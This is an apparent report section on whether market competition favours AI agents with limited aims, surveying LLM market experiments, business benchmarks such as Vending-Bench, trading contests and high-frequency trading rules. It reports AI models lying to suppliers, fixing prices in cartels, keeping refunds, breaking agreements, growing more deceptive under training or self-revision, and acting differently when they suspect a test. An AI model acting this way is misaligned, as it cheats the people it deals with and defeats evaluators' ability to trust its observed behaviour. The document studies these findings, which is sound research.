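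With a lower aspiration level, the agent can settle permanently on an option that is only acceptable. If A's and B's averages in the example are accurate, a hospital satisfied with 90 percent has three more late deliveries per 100 orders than it needs to, for as long as it stays with A. Measured by ordinary regret, this loss keeps growing. Michel and Ortner proposed a measure that counts only shortfalls below the aspiration level, and by that measure there is no loss. Their measure suits a hospital that really is satisfied with 90 percent, though a rival developer would use ordinary regret in its sales pitch.

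Shinriki and colleagues show that when the aspiration level is too high for any option to meet, the agent never settles and keeps returning to options it has tried less. In their simulations, adjusting the level based on experience reduced regret. A purchasing agent with an impossible savings target would likewise keep switching suppliers. To stop, it would need permission to lower its own target.

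## Experiments that apply market selection to language-model agents

A design that performs worse becomes relatively less common only if people keep copying its more successful rivals. Researchers can simulate this selection with language models by setting a payment rule, removing the agents that run out of money and seeing which remain. Other experiments reward success by training a single model or by letting one agent revise its own instructions. Those experiments test the retraining route, because no rival design replaces the original.

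### Twenty prompts in two markets

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, they were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines but were charged 1 unit per token of output, a token being a short piece of text, often part of a word.

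An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the experimenters randomly picked one of the five agents with the highest profit per round and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so none could adapt on purpose.

At the start, agents got 37 percent of answers right and used about 310 tokens per problem. An average agent therefore lost 215 units a round in the market that charged for errors (100 − 0.63 × 500) and 209 in the market that charged for tokens. At either rate, it would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

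Rewriting might push prompts in some direction even without selection. To check, the experimenters added a neutral condition with no money, in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of random survivors. They ran each condition ten times.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, first to last round** | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
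| **Tokens per problem, first to last round** | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| **Founding prompts with descendants at the end (of 20)** | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| **Final agents descended from the most successful founder** | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where nothing rewarded it. That rise is not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that selection may account for only part of the increase to 94 percent. The fall to 10 percent is stronger evidence of selection because accuracy moved in the opposite direction in the neutral condition. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but not the rise in token use where errors were fined.

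Charging for tokens also eliminated most of the variety among prompt lines. In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founding prompt. The neutral populations lost agents just as fast but kept almost seven founding lines, so turnover alone doesn't explain the loss. If a cautious prompt's line had died out, changing the payment rule later could not have brought it back unless rewriting happened to recreate it.

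### Traits that move without a price

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though the market didn't reward wrong answers. The model is right more often when it writes out its working, and the surviving prompts instructed it not to. One read "You are a silent calculator". Biologists call characteristics that change together like this correlated traits. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, so selecting the agents that use the fewest tokens also selects inaccurate ones. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, which means it came from the model and not from the market.

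A limited target could disappear in the same way, or it could spread. Suppose hospitals penalize purchasing agents for invoice mistakes, which favours thorough agents. If thorough agents also tend to keep looking for savings after reaching a 10 percent target, agents that stop at the target will become less common, even though nobody pays for the extra savings. Charging for computing time might have the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have measured which traits go along with stopping early.

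The experiment used one model and one kind of task. Its agents never traded or negotiated, unlike the models in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. It is still the clearest demonstration that market selection can change a population of agents without anyone intending the result. The model never changed, so the closest commercial equivalent is a developer that tries many prompts and keeps the profitable ones.

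### Training one model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied selection through training, which changes the model itself rather than a prompt that a developer can restore in seconds. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the version that the majority preferred. The other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. The experiment had no population of competing agents and no bankruptcy. Each model competed with its own drafts, and training strengthened whatever the winning drafts had in common.

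The trained models won more often than their untrained versions. Their best results were 6.3 percentage points above an even split in sales, 4.9 in elections and 7.5 on social media. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

To measure misbehaviour, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a fixed question about each message. For disinformation, GPT-4o checked whether the message introduced numbers that were not in the source. For sales, it looked for unfair or deceptive practices, and for populism, charged phrases such as "take back". Human labels on 100 examples mostly matched GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o missed several posts that people thought encouraged unsafe behaviour.

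The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation. Both rises started from low rates. The share of Qwen's posts with invented numbers went from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, and the share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive went from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. Three checks of the untrained Llama model gave rates between 1.8 and 2.5 percent, so the rise in deceptive pitches could easily be noise. The two sales figures also come from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deception by only 5.7 percent, and the run that raised it by 14 percent gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures likewise pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation and 12.5 percent rise in populism.

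The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by traits such as age and income, populism still rose by 19 percent on average and deceptive marketing by 18 percent, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. With the original audience, Llama's social media disinformation fell by up to 29 percent even as its posts became more popular. Training for approval seems to change traits that nobody rewarded, but not always in a harmful direction.

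All the agents had instructions to stay faithful to their source, but training rewarded only the audience's choice. An instruction to stop at 10 percent could weaken similarly if a developer trained the purchasing agent on total savings. A KL penalty might slow this. Kaczér and colleagues, whom El and Zou cite, found that such penalties reduced a related kind of misalignment but lowered performance.

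### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

Competitive pressure can also change how agents revise their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants a web shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The junior developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the senior developer needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly meet both limits. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say, while a separate auditor compares their statements with the truth. After one session, one bidder reflects on the outcome and rewrites its instructions.

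With no guidance about deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 8 to 44 percent after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 52 to 68 percent. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 64 to 78 percent.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues can't support their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common. A single agent made a single rewrite, and there was no population in which one strategy could displace another. At least 84 percent of sessions also already contained falsehoods before any rewriting. The starting win rates are puzzling because the opposing bidder won at most 8 percent of the same single-offer contests, even though the client was instructed to choose a winner. The true size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

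In a smaller test, the researchers told some agents to win without lying because "being caught will ruin your reputation". Gemini then won every contest, but the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40 percent of its turns. Qwen won 67 percent of the time in nine unfamiliar scenarios using the strategy it had developed under this guidance, compared with 100 percent for a strategy developed with encouragement to deceive. Lying could not actually damage a bidder's reputation, because the client never learned the truth and reputations did not carry over to the next contract.

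### Restraint over many generations

Reputation did matter in an earlier experiment. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which a donor gives away part of its money and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, along with some of the history behind that gift. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Selection acted on a population, as in the arithmetic markets, but these agents knew the rules and could plan.

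Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, but only three of the five runs succeeded. Donors in those three runs initially gave an average of 50 to 54 percent of their money, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. GPT-4o's populations became less cooperative in all five runs. Cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents rose in several runs, then fell sharply. When the researchers let donors pay to destroy part of a recipient's money, Claude's populations almost never used the option and grew richer, while Gemini's agents used it in 14 percent of encounters and became poorer.

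These models are old now, and each population contained only one of them, so the results don't show that Claude would displace GPT-4o in a shared market. Vallinder and Hughes also had no neutral condition to isolate the effect of selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so part of the improvement may have come from how the model rewrites strategies rather than from selection.

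Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mixed three models in a population of 512 simulated users. Each user had one model and either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, and tended to copy users with higher earnings. In one game, agents harvested a shared resource such as a forest. When they played in groups of four, 56 percent of users ended up Collective, and total earnings were 91 percent of the way from the lowest possible to the highest. In groups of 64, only 19 percent ended up Collective, and total earnings were 15 percent of the way.

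Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained agents, which then earn so much that others copy them. The game's rules also give agents more reason for restraint in small groups. If one agent doubles its harvest while the others hold back, the next round's forest is 16 percent smaller in a group of four but less than 1 percent smaller in a group of 64, where the greedy agent loses little from the damage it causes. A hospital whose agent pays suppliers promptly is like a member of the large group, because rival hospitals also benefit when those suppliers stay in business.

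This comes closest to a competition between restrained and unrestrained agents, but a Collective agent is not necessarily bounded, since it may harvest slowly to maximize the group's total.

### What the payment rule would have to price

In the arithmetic market, a large enough fine for errors could have protected accuracy even with a charge for tokens. The average agent at the end of the accuracy market used 443 tokens per problem and had a 6 percent error rate, while the average agent at the end of the token market used 160 tokens and had a 90 percent error rate. The more accurate agent spends 283 more units on tokens per problem and makes 0.84 fewer errors, so it earns more once the fine exceeds 283 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 337 units. With a fine of 500 units, it would need at least 473 units per answer to break even, but the experimenters paid 100.

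A fine works only if someone detects the error. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes markets in which sellers know more than their customers about what the customers need. Language models playing the sellers often committed fraud, and those playing the buyers rarely punished it enough because they looked mostly at prices.

When misconduct is penalized, restrained agents can outcompete others even if they don't understand the incentives. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models competed for upvotes by posting memes, with a 30 percent chance that the platform would remove a harmful one. The three models that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that chose the most came last. But telling a model that its survival depended on its earnings raised its share of harmful choices by 15 percentage points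 on average. Models also chose harmful memes more often after a removal (63 percent) than after a clean round (35 percent). That doesn't prove that removals failed to deter them, because the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most removals. The experimenters didn't replace losing models with copies of winning ones. If they had, harmful posting might well have declined even if no individual model learned from the penalties.

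Suppose relying on one syringe supplier adds a 2 percent chance of a serious shortage each year. The cost-minimizing purchasing agent saves €80,000 more than the ten-percent agent, so for a developer paid according to savings, the ten-percent agent would be the better product only if each shortage carried a charge of more than €4 million (80,000 ÷ 0.02). As with shared losses, such a charge gives the developer a reason to keep the backup supplier, but not the limited target.

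The hospital could select directly for stopping by paying a flat fee for reaching 10 percent and nothing for further savings, and by having the developer pay for computing time. The token market worked much like this, since extra effort cost money and earned nothing, and it strongly favoured agents that did less. It also shows why the hospital would have to check that the savings were real and the stockroom was full. Otherwise, selection would favour whichever agent could appear to reach 10 percent at the lowest cost.

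None of these experiments makes agents with bounded aims compete against agents with unbounded ones, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. The method Pilgrim and colleagues used could test this with modest changes. Half the agents could start with "cut costs by 10 percent" and half with "cut costs as far as you can", in simulated hospitals whose suppliers occasionally fail. One market could pay for every euro saved and another could pay a flat fee for reaching the target. The experiment would also need a neutral condition, because a model that rewrites "by 10 percent" many times might drop the limit even without market pressure.

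## Contests between AI models in business and trading

Several public contests have commercial AI models compete at making money. Every model is told to earn as much as it can, so none has a bounded aim, but some lie to suppliers and fix prices while others refuse. The results are direct evidence of how much limits on conduct reduce an agent's earnings, but only indirect evidence of how much a limited target would reduce them.

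### A simulated year with a vending machine

The main example is *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Each model starts with $500 and one simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. Suppliers may overcharge, swap the goods, deliver late or close down, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Andon Labs instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance after a year. Its score is that balance, usually averaged over five runs.

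In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade stock and agree on prices, but each is scored separately. Nobody replaces the losers with copies of the winner, so the Arena lacks the selection that Pilgrim and colleagues imposed on their prompts. Its results show which model would have the advantage if buyers chose by final balance.

### Who won in 2026

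Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead in February. Inc. reported that it averaged about $8,017 when running alone, 46 percent more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena it formed a cartel to fix prices, according to Futurism, and it once offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then kept the money. Misconduct looked profitable, but the results of later Arena rounds were less clear. In the table, the GPT models come from OpenAI, Grok from xAI, Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Opus and Fable from Anthropic.

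| Arena round | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **April** | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 used clean tactics; Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| **May** | Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| **June** | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
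| **July** | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one |
| **September** | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None colluded; all three lied to suppliers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the April result, and Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* relayed his post. Altman had an obvious interest in the result, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also cites GPT-5.5 as a model that scored well without misconduct. Running alone, GPT-5.5 averages $7,524, far below Opus 4.7's $10,937, yet it won when the two shared a location. A model's rank can therefore depend on its rivals, as *An Economy of AI Agents* suggested.

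Fable 5's results are the best evidence that cheating doesn't guarantee success. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to start a cartel in five games. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock and lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer, yet it came last. One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel, so it could undercut any price the others agreed on. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A difference that large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude.

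The July round was closer, with GPT-5.6 Sol finishing about $400 ahead of Opus 5 even though it paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54. TechFeed reported that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A developer's own audit may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it competes for money.

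In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. It was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Four games is a small sample. If three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three out of four games a third of the time, though GPT-6 Sol's lead of more than $2,400 makes luck a less likely explanation.

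### Whether restraint cost the models money

News coverage sometimes overstates how much misconduct earned. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 set a record while fabricating bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. But the record balance of $11,182 came from solo runs, where Opus 5 had no rivals to make a truce with, and it came second when it did have rivals.

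Despite the title of Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* (2026), most of Opus 4.8's losses had causes other than good behaviour. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price up even after sales stopped.

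Andon Labs then reran Opus 4.8 at "High" reasoning effort instead of "Max", and it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. The company suspects that memory was the problem. At "Max", Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it filled its context window sooner and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Since the reasoning setting changed earnings this much, we would need further evidence to attribute a fall in earnings between two models to ethics.

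Negotiation is harder to separate from honesty, because a lie can lower a price. Opus 4.7, one of the models that lied to suppliers, got them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In a September run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false quote. That saved 26 percent, or $350 on a thousand sodas, although the supplier might have offered an honest buyer a discount too.

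A model can negotiate well without lying. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average in Andon Labs' September comparison, at $15,515, and the company found that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, averaged $14,428. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. However, a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra's lead shrinks from $1,087 to $381, well within the published margin of error of $1,074 on its score. A buyer who cared only about profit would have little reason here to prefer either honesty or dishonesty, and might take the cheaper model.

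Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when running alone, $9,235 compared with $11,182. Its refusal to collude can't explain that difference, because it had no rivals to collude with in those runs.

Refunds are a more direct cost of good conduct. If the July refund totals are averages per game, as the balances are, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $646 more in refunds than Opus 5, or about 9 percent of its final balance. The simulation may exaggerate this cost. Andon Labs lists price, season, weather and day of the week among the factors that affect sales, but doesn't mention reputation, so paying a refund may not bring customers back. A real shop would probably recover some of the money through repeat business.

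Differences in skill still affect earnings much more than costs such as refunds do. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, four times what Astra earns. A model can make up for $646 in refunds many times over by finding better suppliers. But if several models came close to $63,000, unpaid refunds could decide which finished first, and the pressure to cheat would be greater than it is now.

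### How a limited target would score

This benchmark scores models by their final balance, so an agent with a limited target would do badly however skilled it was. An agent that aimed for $5,000, reached it on day 200 and stopped trading would still pay $2 a day for the remaining 165 days and finish with $4,670. It would score far below the tenth-placed model on the September leaderboard, which averaged $7,343, even if its owner wanted only $5,000.

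An average can also hide an advantage in reliability. If a bounded agent ends all five runs with $8,000, and a maximizer ends four with $11,000 and one with $100, the maximizer has the higher arithmetic mean, $8,820. But its geometric mean is only about $4,300, and that is the better guide for an owner who reinvests everything each year. Andon Labs offers both means on its leaderboard page.

A model can act unambitiously for reasons other than its aim. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a vending-machine simulation in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), after placing orders too small for wholesale prices and bargaining weakly. It suspected throughout that it was in a test, recalling a paper on how the simulation models demand and taking a supplier's closure for a trap. A prospective buyer of the model who saw only its small orders might think it had a modest target.

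This suspicion also makes it harder to predict how models would behave in a real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated, so it might behave better with real ones. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, but apparently to avoid punishment rather than because it objected to collusion, so it might behave worse where it expected nobody to check.

### Shops with real customers

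Real customers exploited a different weakness in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit but lost money. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, it announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

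This agent was accommodating, not bounded, since no level of profit would have made it stop. A firm target might even have helped. A purchasing agent that must save 10 percent has a reason to refuse a supplier who pleads for a higher price, at least until it reaches the target. Competition would quickly eliminate an agent that anyone could talk into a loss, but that would be no evidence that it would also eliminate agents that earn a set amount and stop.

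Sales from shops run by AI models are still too small to rank the models by profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by six different language models. The machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods in total to more than 500 people, or about $2,000 per machine before costs.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026, all 15 listed businesses were losing money, and ten had made no sales. The business with the smallest loss, $18, had no sales, while one with four sales had lost $177. If an investor closed the biggest loss-makers at this stage, the survivors would mostly be businesses that had spent very little. Selection over a short period can therefore favour agents that do almost nothing, including ones that would never make a profit.

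### Trading contests and luck

In Alpha Arena, a contest the AI company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model about 5 percent. The other four lost between roughly 31 and 63 percent, with GPT-5 last. Trading less often didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro made more than 200 trades and lost over half its money, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about as few trades as Qwen and lost 31 percent.

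Each model had a single account for about two and a half weeks, so the winner could easily have won by luck, and an investor who copied it might not be copying skill. Suppose six traders have no skill, and their returns average zero with a standard deviation of 20 percent. On average, the best of the six will be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 25 percent, slightly more than Qwen made.

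DeepSeek's account more than doubled before losing most of the gain. If the model had been told to stop once it was up 50 percent, it would have finished ahead of Qwen. That target is chosen in hindsight, though, and a target doesn't improve the average result when prices move unpredictably. In a fair game, a trader who plays until it is 50 percent up or broke will reach the target two times in three, and it breaks even on average because ⅔ × 1.5 = 1. Such a trader would look successful in most short trials, but an investor who kept funding it would eventually discover that it had no skill.

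AI-Trader, a study by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, compared six models using live prices for US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. Most of the models earned poor returns and managed risk badly, and models with greater general ability weren't always better traders. Those that controlled risk well coped better when they moved from one market to another. This supports limiting borrowing and the size of each bet, but an agent maximizing long-run growth would adopt those limits too.

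## Selection among high-frequency trading algorithms

A contest that gives each AI model one trading account for a few weeks can't separate skill from luck, but high-frequency trading firms' algorithms are tested thousands of times a day. These firms' computers buy and sell shares and other assets within millionths of a second, mostly with the firms' own money. Many of the firms are market makers, which constantly offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference (the "spread"). According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s.

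High-frequency trading comes closer than almost any other market to direct selection between algorithms. Shares in a company are interchangeable, so a weak trading firm can't rely on a brand or loyal customers, as a weak manufacturer can. A firm learns almost immediately whether an order succeeded, and it can revise its algorithm overnight. If competition eliminates bounded aims in any market, it should do so in high-frequency trading.

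### A race for a stale quote

Suppose a market maker in London is offering 400 shares at £10.00 each. The price of stock-index futures then jumps in Chicago, which makes the shares worth £10.005. The London offer is now out of date, or "stale", and whoever accepts it gains £2. Several firms' algorithms detect the Chicago price at almost the same moment and send buy orders, while the market maker's algorithm sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if a buy order is first in line, the firm that sent it gets the £2 and the others receive notices that they were too late. Traders call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a computer responds.

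Public market data leave out failed attempts, so for years nobody could count these races. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies on 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the messages came too close together for one to be a reaction to the other.

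The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the loser had reached the exchange before the winner, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

For an average FTSE 100 share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They also had most of the losing entries, because they entered so many races. A typical prize was about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Other traders pay for this through wider spreads, which market makers charge because they expect to be caught with stale quotes.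 Eliminating the races would cut that cost of trading by an estimated 17 percent.

Those data are eleven years old. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, found orders still arriving within microseconds of each other. It treats races as the leading explanation, though CME's public data don't include the failed attempts that would confirm it.

### Being fast and being fastest

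*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks between 2010 and 2014. It measured a firm's reaction time by how soon the firm traded again after somebody accepted one of its standing offers. The fastest firm earned about 51,000 kronor a day, compared with about 11,000 for firms outside the top five. Once the analysis accounted for how firms ranked by speed, absolute speed made no significant difference to earnings. The fastest firms earned more because they captured more of the trades, and their earnings per krona traded were no higher.

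Fast firms might earn more because they are better run, so the study also looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to computers housed next to its own. In the three cases where a firm rose in the speed ranking, average revenue went from about 9,500 to 52,800 kronor a day. In the four cases where a firm fell, average revenue stayed at around 32,000 kronor. Seven cases are very few, but the results are consistent with the larger comparison.

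When profit depends only on rank, an algorithm with a fixed target can become unprofitable even if it doesn't change. An algorithm built to react within 100 microseconds, and no faster, would have been among the five fastest in 2010. By 2014 the leader's reaction time had fallen from about 62 microseconds to 10, the rest of the top five had nearly caught up, and the same algorithm's orders would have arrived too late. By contrast, the hospital's 10 percent saving is worth €100,000 however much other hospitals save.

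*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* compares the speed race to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to invest in speed to protect itself from the others, even though all of them would save money if none did. The race can also make trading systems less reliable. *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) reports that high-frequency traders would rather have the fastest connection, even if it sometimes fails, than a slower one that always works. It adds that the race should end once another dollar spent on technology brings no extra return. A firm that stopped spending more at that point would still be maximizing its returns.

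Most of the increase in trading speed in Sweden probably came from established firms upgrading their own algorithms, which is more like retraining than losing market share. Newcomers to a stock were slower than the incumbents, earned less and were more likely to leave. Revenue concentration hardly changed in five years. Firms that did well one month tended to do well the next, so luck alone does not explain their success.

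Selection among firms was much looser than selection among orders. Baron and colleagues found that only about half of the firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds. The average reaction time stayed at about 25 milliseconds, which by 2014 was thousands of times the leader's. Many slower firms still made money, perhaps because they were better at interpreting news or other traders' orders. Five high-frequency firms with public accounts kept between 27 and 65 percent of their trading revenue as profit. Such firms could give up a lot of income and still meet Alchian's test of covering their costs, although firms that publish accounts are likely to be among the more successful.

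### Limits around a maximizer

High-frequency firms cap the position an algorithm may build up, and many halt it automatically once its losses pass a set amount. At the median firm that Baron and colleagues studied, the largest position during the day was 18 percent of the day's trading volume. Small positions reduce the damage when prices move suddenly, and they help explain how Virtu, one of the firms in the study, reported a single losing day out of 1,238.

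Firms with tighter limits tended to earn more. When a firm's peak position was one standard deviation larger relative to its trading volume, its revenue was about 21,000 kronor a day lower. This doesn't prove that tight limits raise earnings. Some of the association may come from trading volume, because the ratio falls automatically when a firm trades more, and firms that trade more tend to earn more.

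Regulators require some of these limits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, announced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to check each order against preset credit or capital thresholds before it reaches an exchange, and to block orders that look like mistakes. The broker must normally control these checks, rather than the customer whose algorithm is trading. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place orders worth $720 million. The European Union's MiFID II rules similarly require preset trading and credit thresholds for customers who trade through a firm's direct electronic connection, according to Markets Media's *Market access rule the critical test for compliance*.

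Position limits and loss limits are constraints on a maximizer. An algorithm with a position limit of €1 million looks for every profitable trade that fits within the limit, and when it sells some shares it resumes searching. A loss limit does make it stop, but after it loses money rather than after it reaches a profit target. A bounded aim would be an instruction to earn €10,000 and then stop trading for the day. In a market with a race every minute, an algorithm that met this target by midday would leave the afternoon's profits to its rivals, and nobody would compensate its owner for stopping early.

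A market maker's preference for ending the day with few shares is the closest these trading algorithms come to a limited target. It resembles the bounded subtasks within a larger maximizing system that Dima and colleagues describe. The firm wants a small position because large ones are risky, and it would presumably change the target if a different one earned more.

### Whether the checks cost firms ground

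Before the US rule took effect, customers could use "naked" access to send orders to an exchange under a broker's name without going through the broker's checks. Markets Media reports that many traders preferred it because the checks slowed their orders. This is fairly good evidence that the market penalized voluntary restraint, since a broker that insisted on checking every order risked losing its fastest customers to one that didn't.

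The rule removed that choice. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened after the rule's last provision came into force in November 2011. The new checks delayed orders, and some strategies that had relied on the speed of unchecked orders left the market. Market makers had more time to update stale quotes, so they lost less to faster traders, and competition led them to pass all of the savings on to other traders as lower costs.

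Some firms may still have suffered more than others. Markets Media's *Market access rule debated* reports a 2011 warning from Adam Afshar, the head of a trading firm that used AI, that brokers would trade fast while their customers traded more slowly. Pressure on the limits also continues under a common rule, because a firm can set its thresholds too high. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists failings such as unreasonable capital thresholds and orders that firms wrongly excluded from their checks. The rule also didn't prevent Knight Capital's disastrous software failure in 2012.

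A single firm that limited its order sizes would have lost business, but the limit survived once it applied to every firm. That is encouraging for bounded aims, but a rule against oversized orders leaves almost all of a trader's profit available. A rule that made every algorithm stop after earning a set amount would take away far more, and firms would have a much stronger reason to evade it.

### Changing what the exchange rewards

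A change in the exchange's rules can make speed less valuable without limiting any algorithm. Latency arbitrage exists because exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one by one. Under frequent batch auctions, an exchange instead collects orders for a short interval and executes them together at a single price. In the London example, firms that wanted the 400 shares at £10.00 would all bid in the same auction. Each could gain by slightly outbidding the others, which would push the price towards £10.005 and leave little profit to take from the market maker.

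If auctions took place every tenth of a second, a firm with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit only from news that arrived just before an auction, in time for its own order but too late for its rivals'. That would be about one piece of news in 10,000. The firms would still maximize profit, but they would compete on price and have little reason to pay for more speed.

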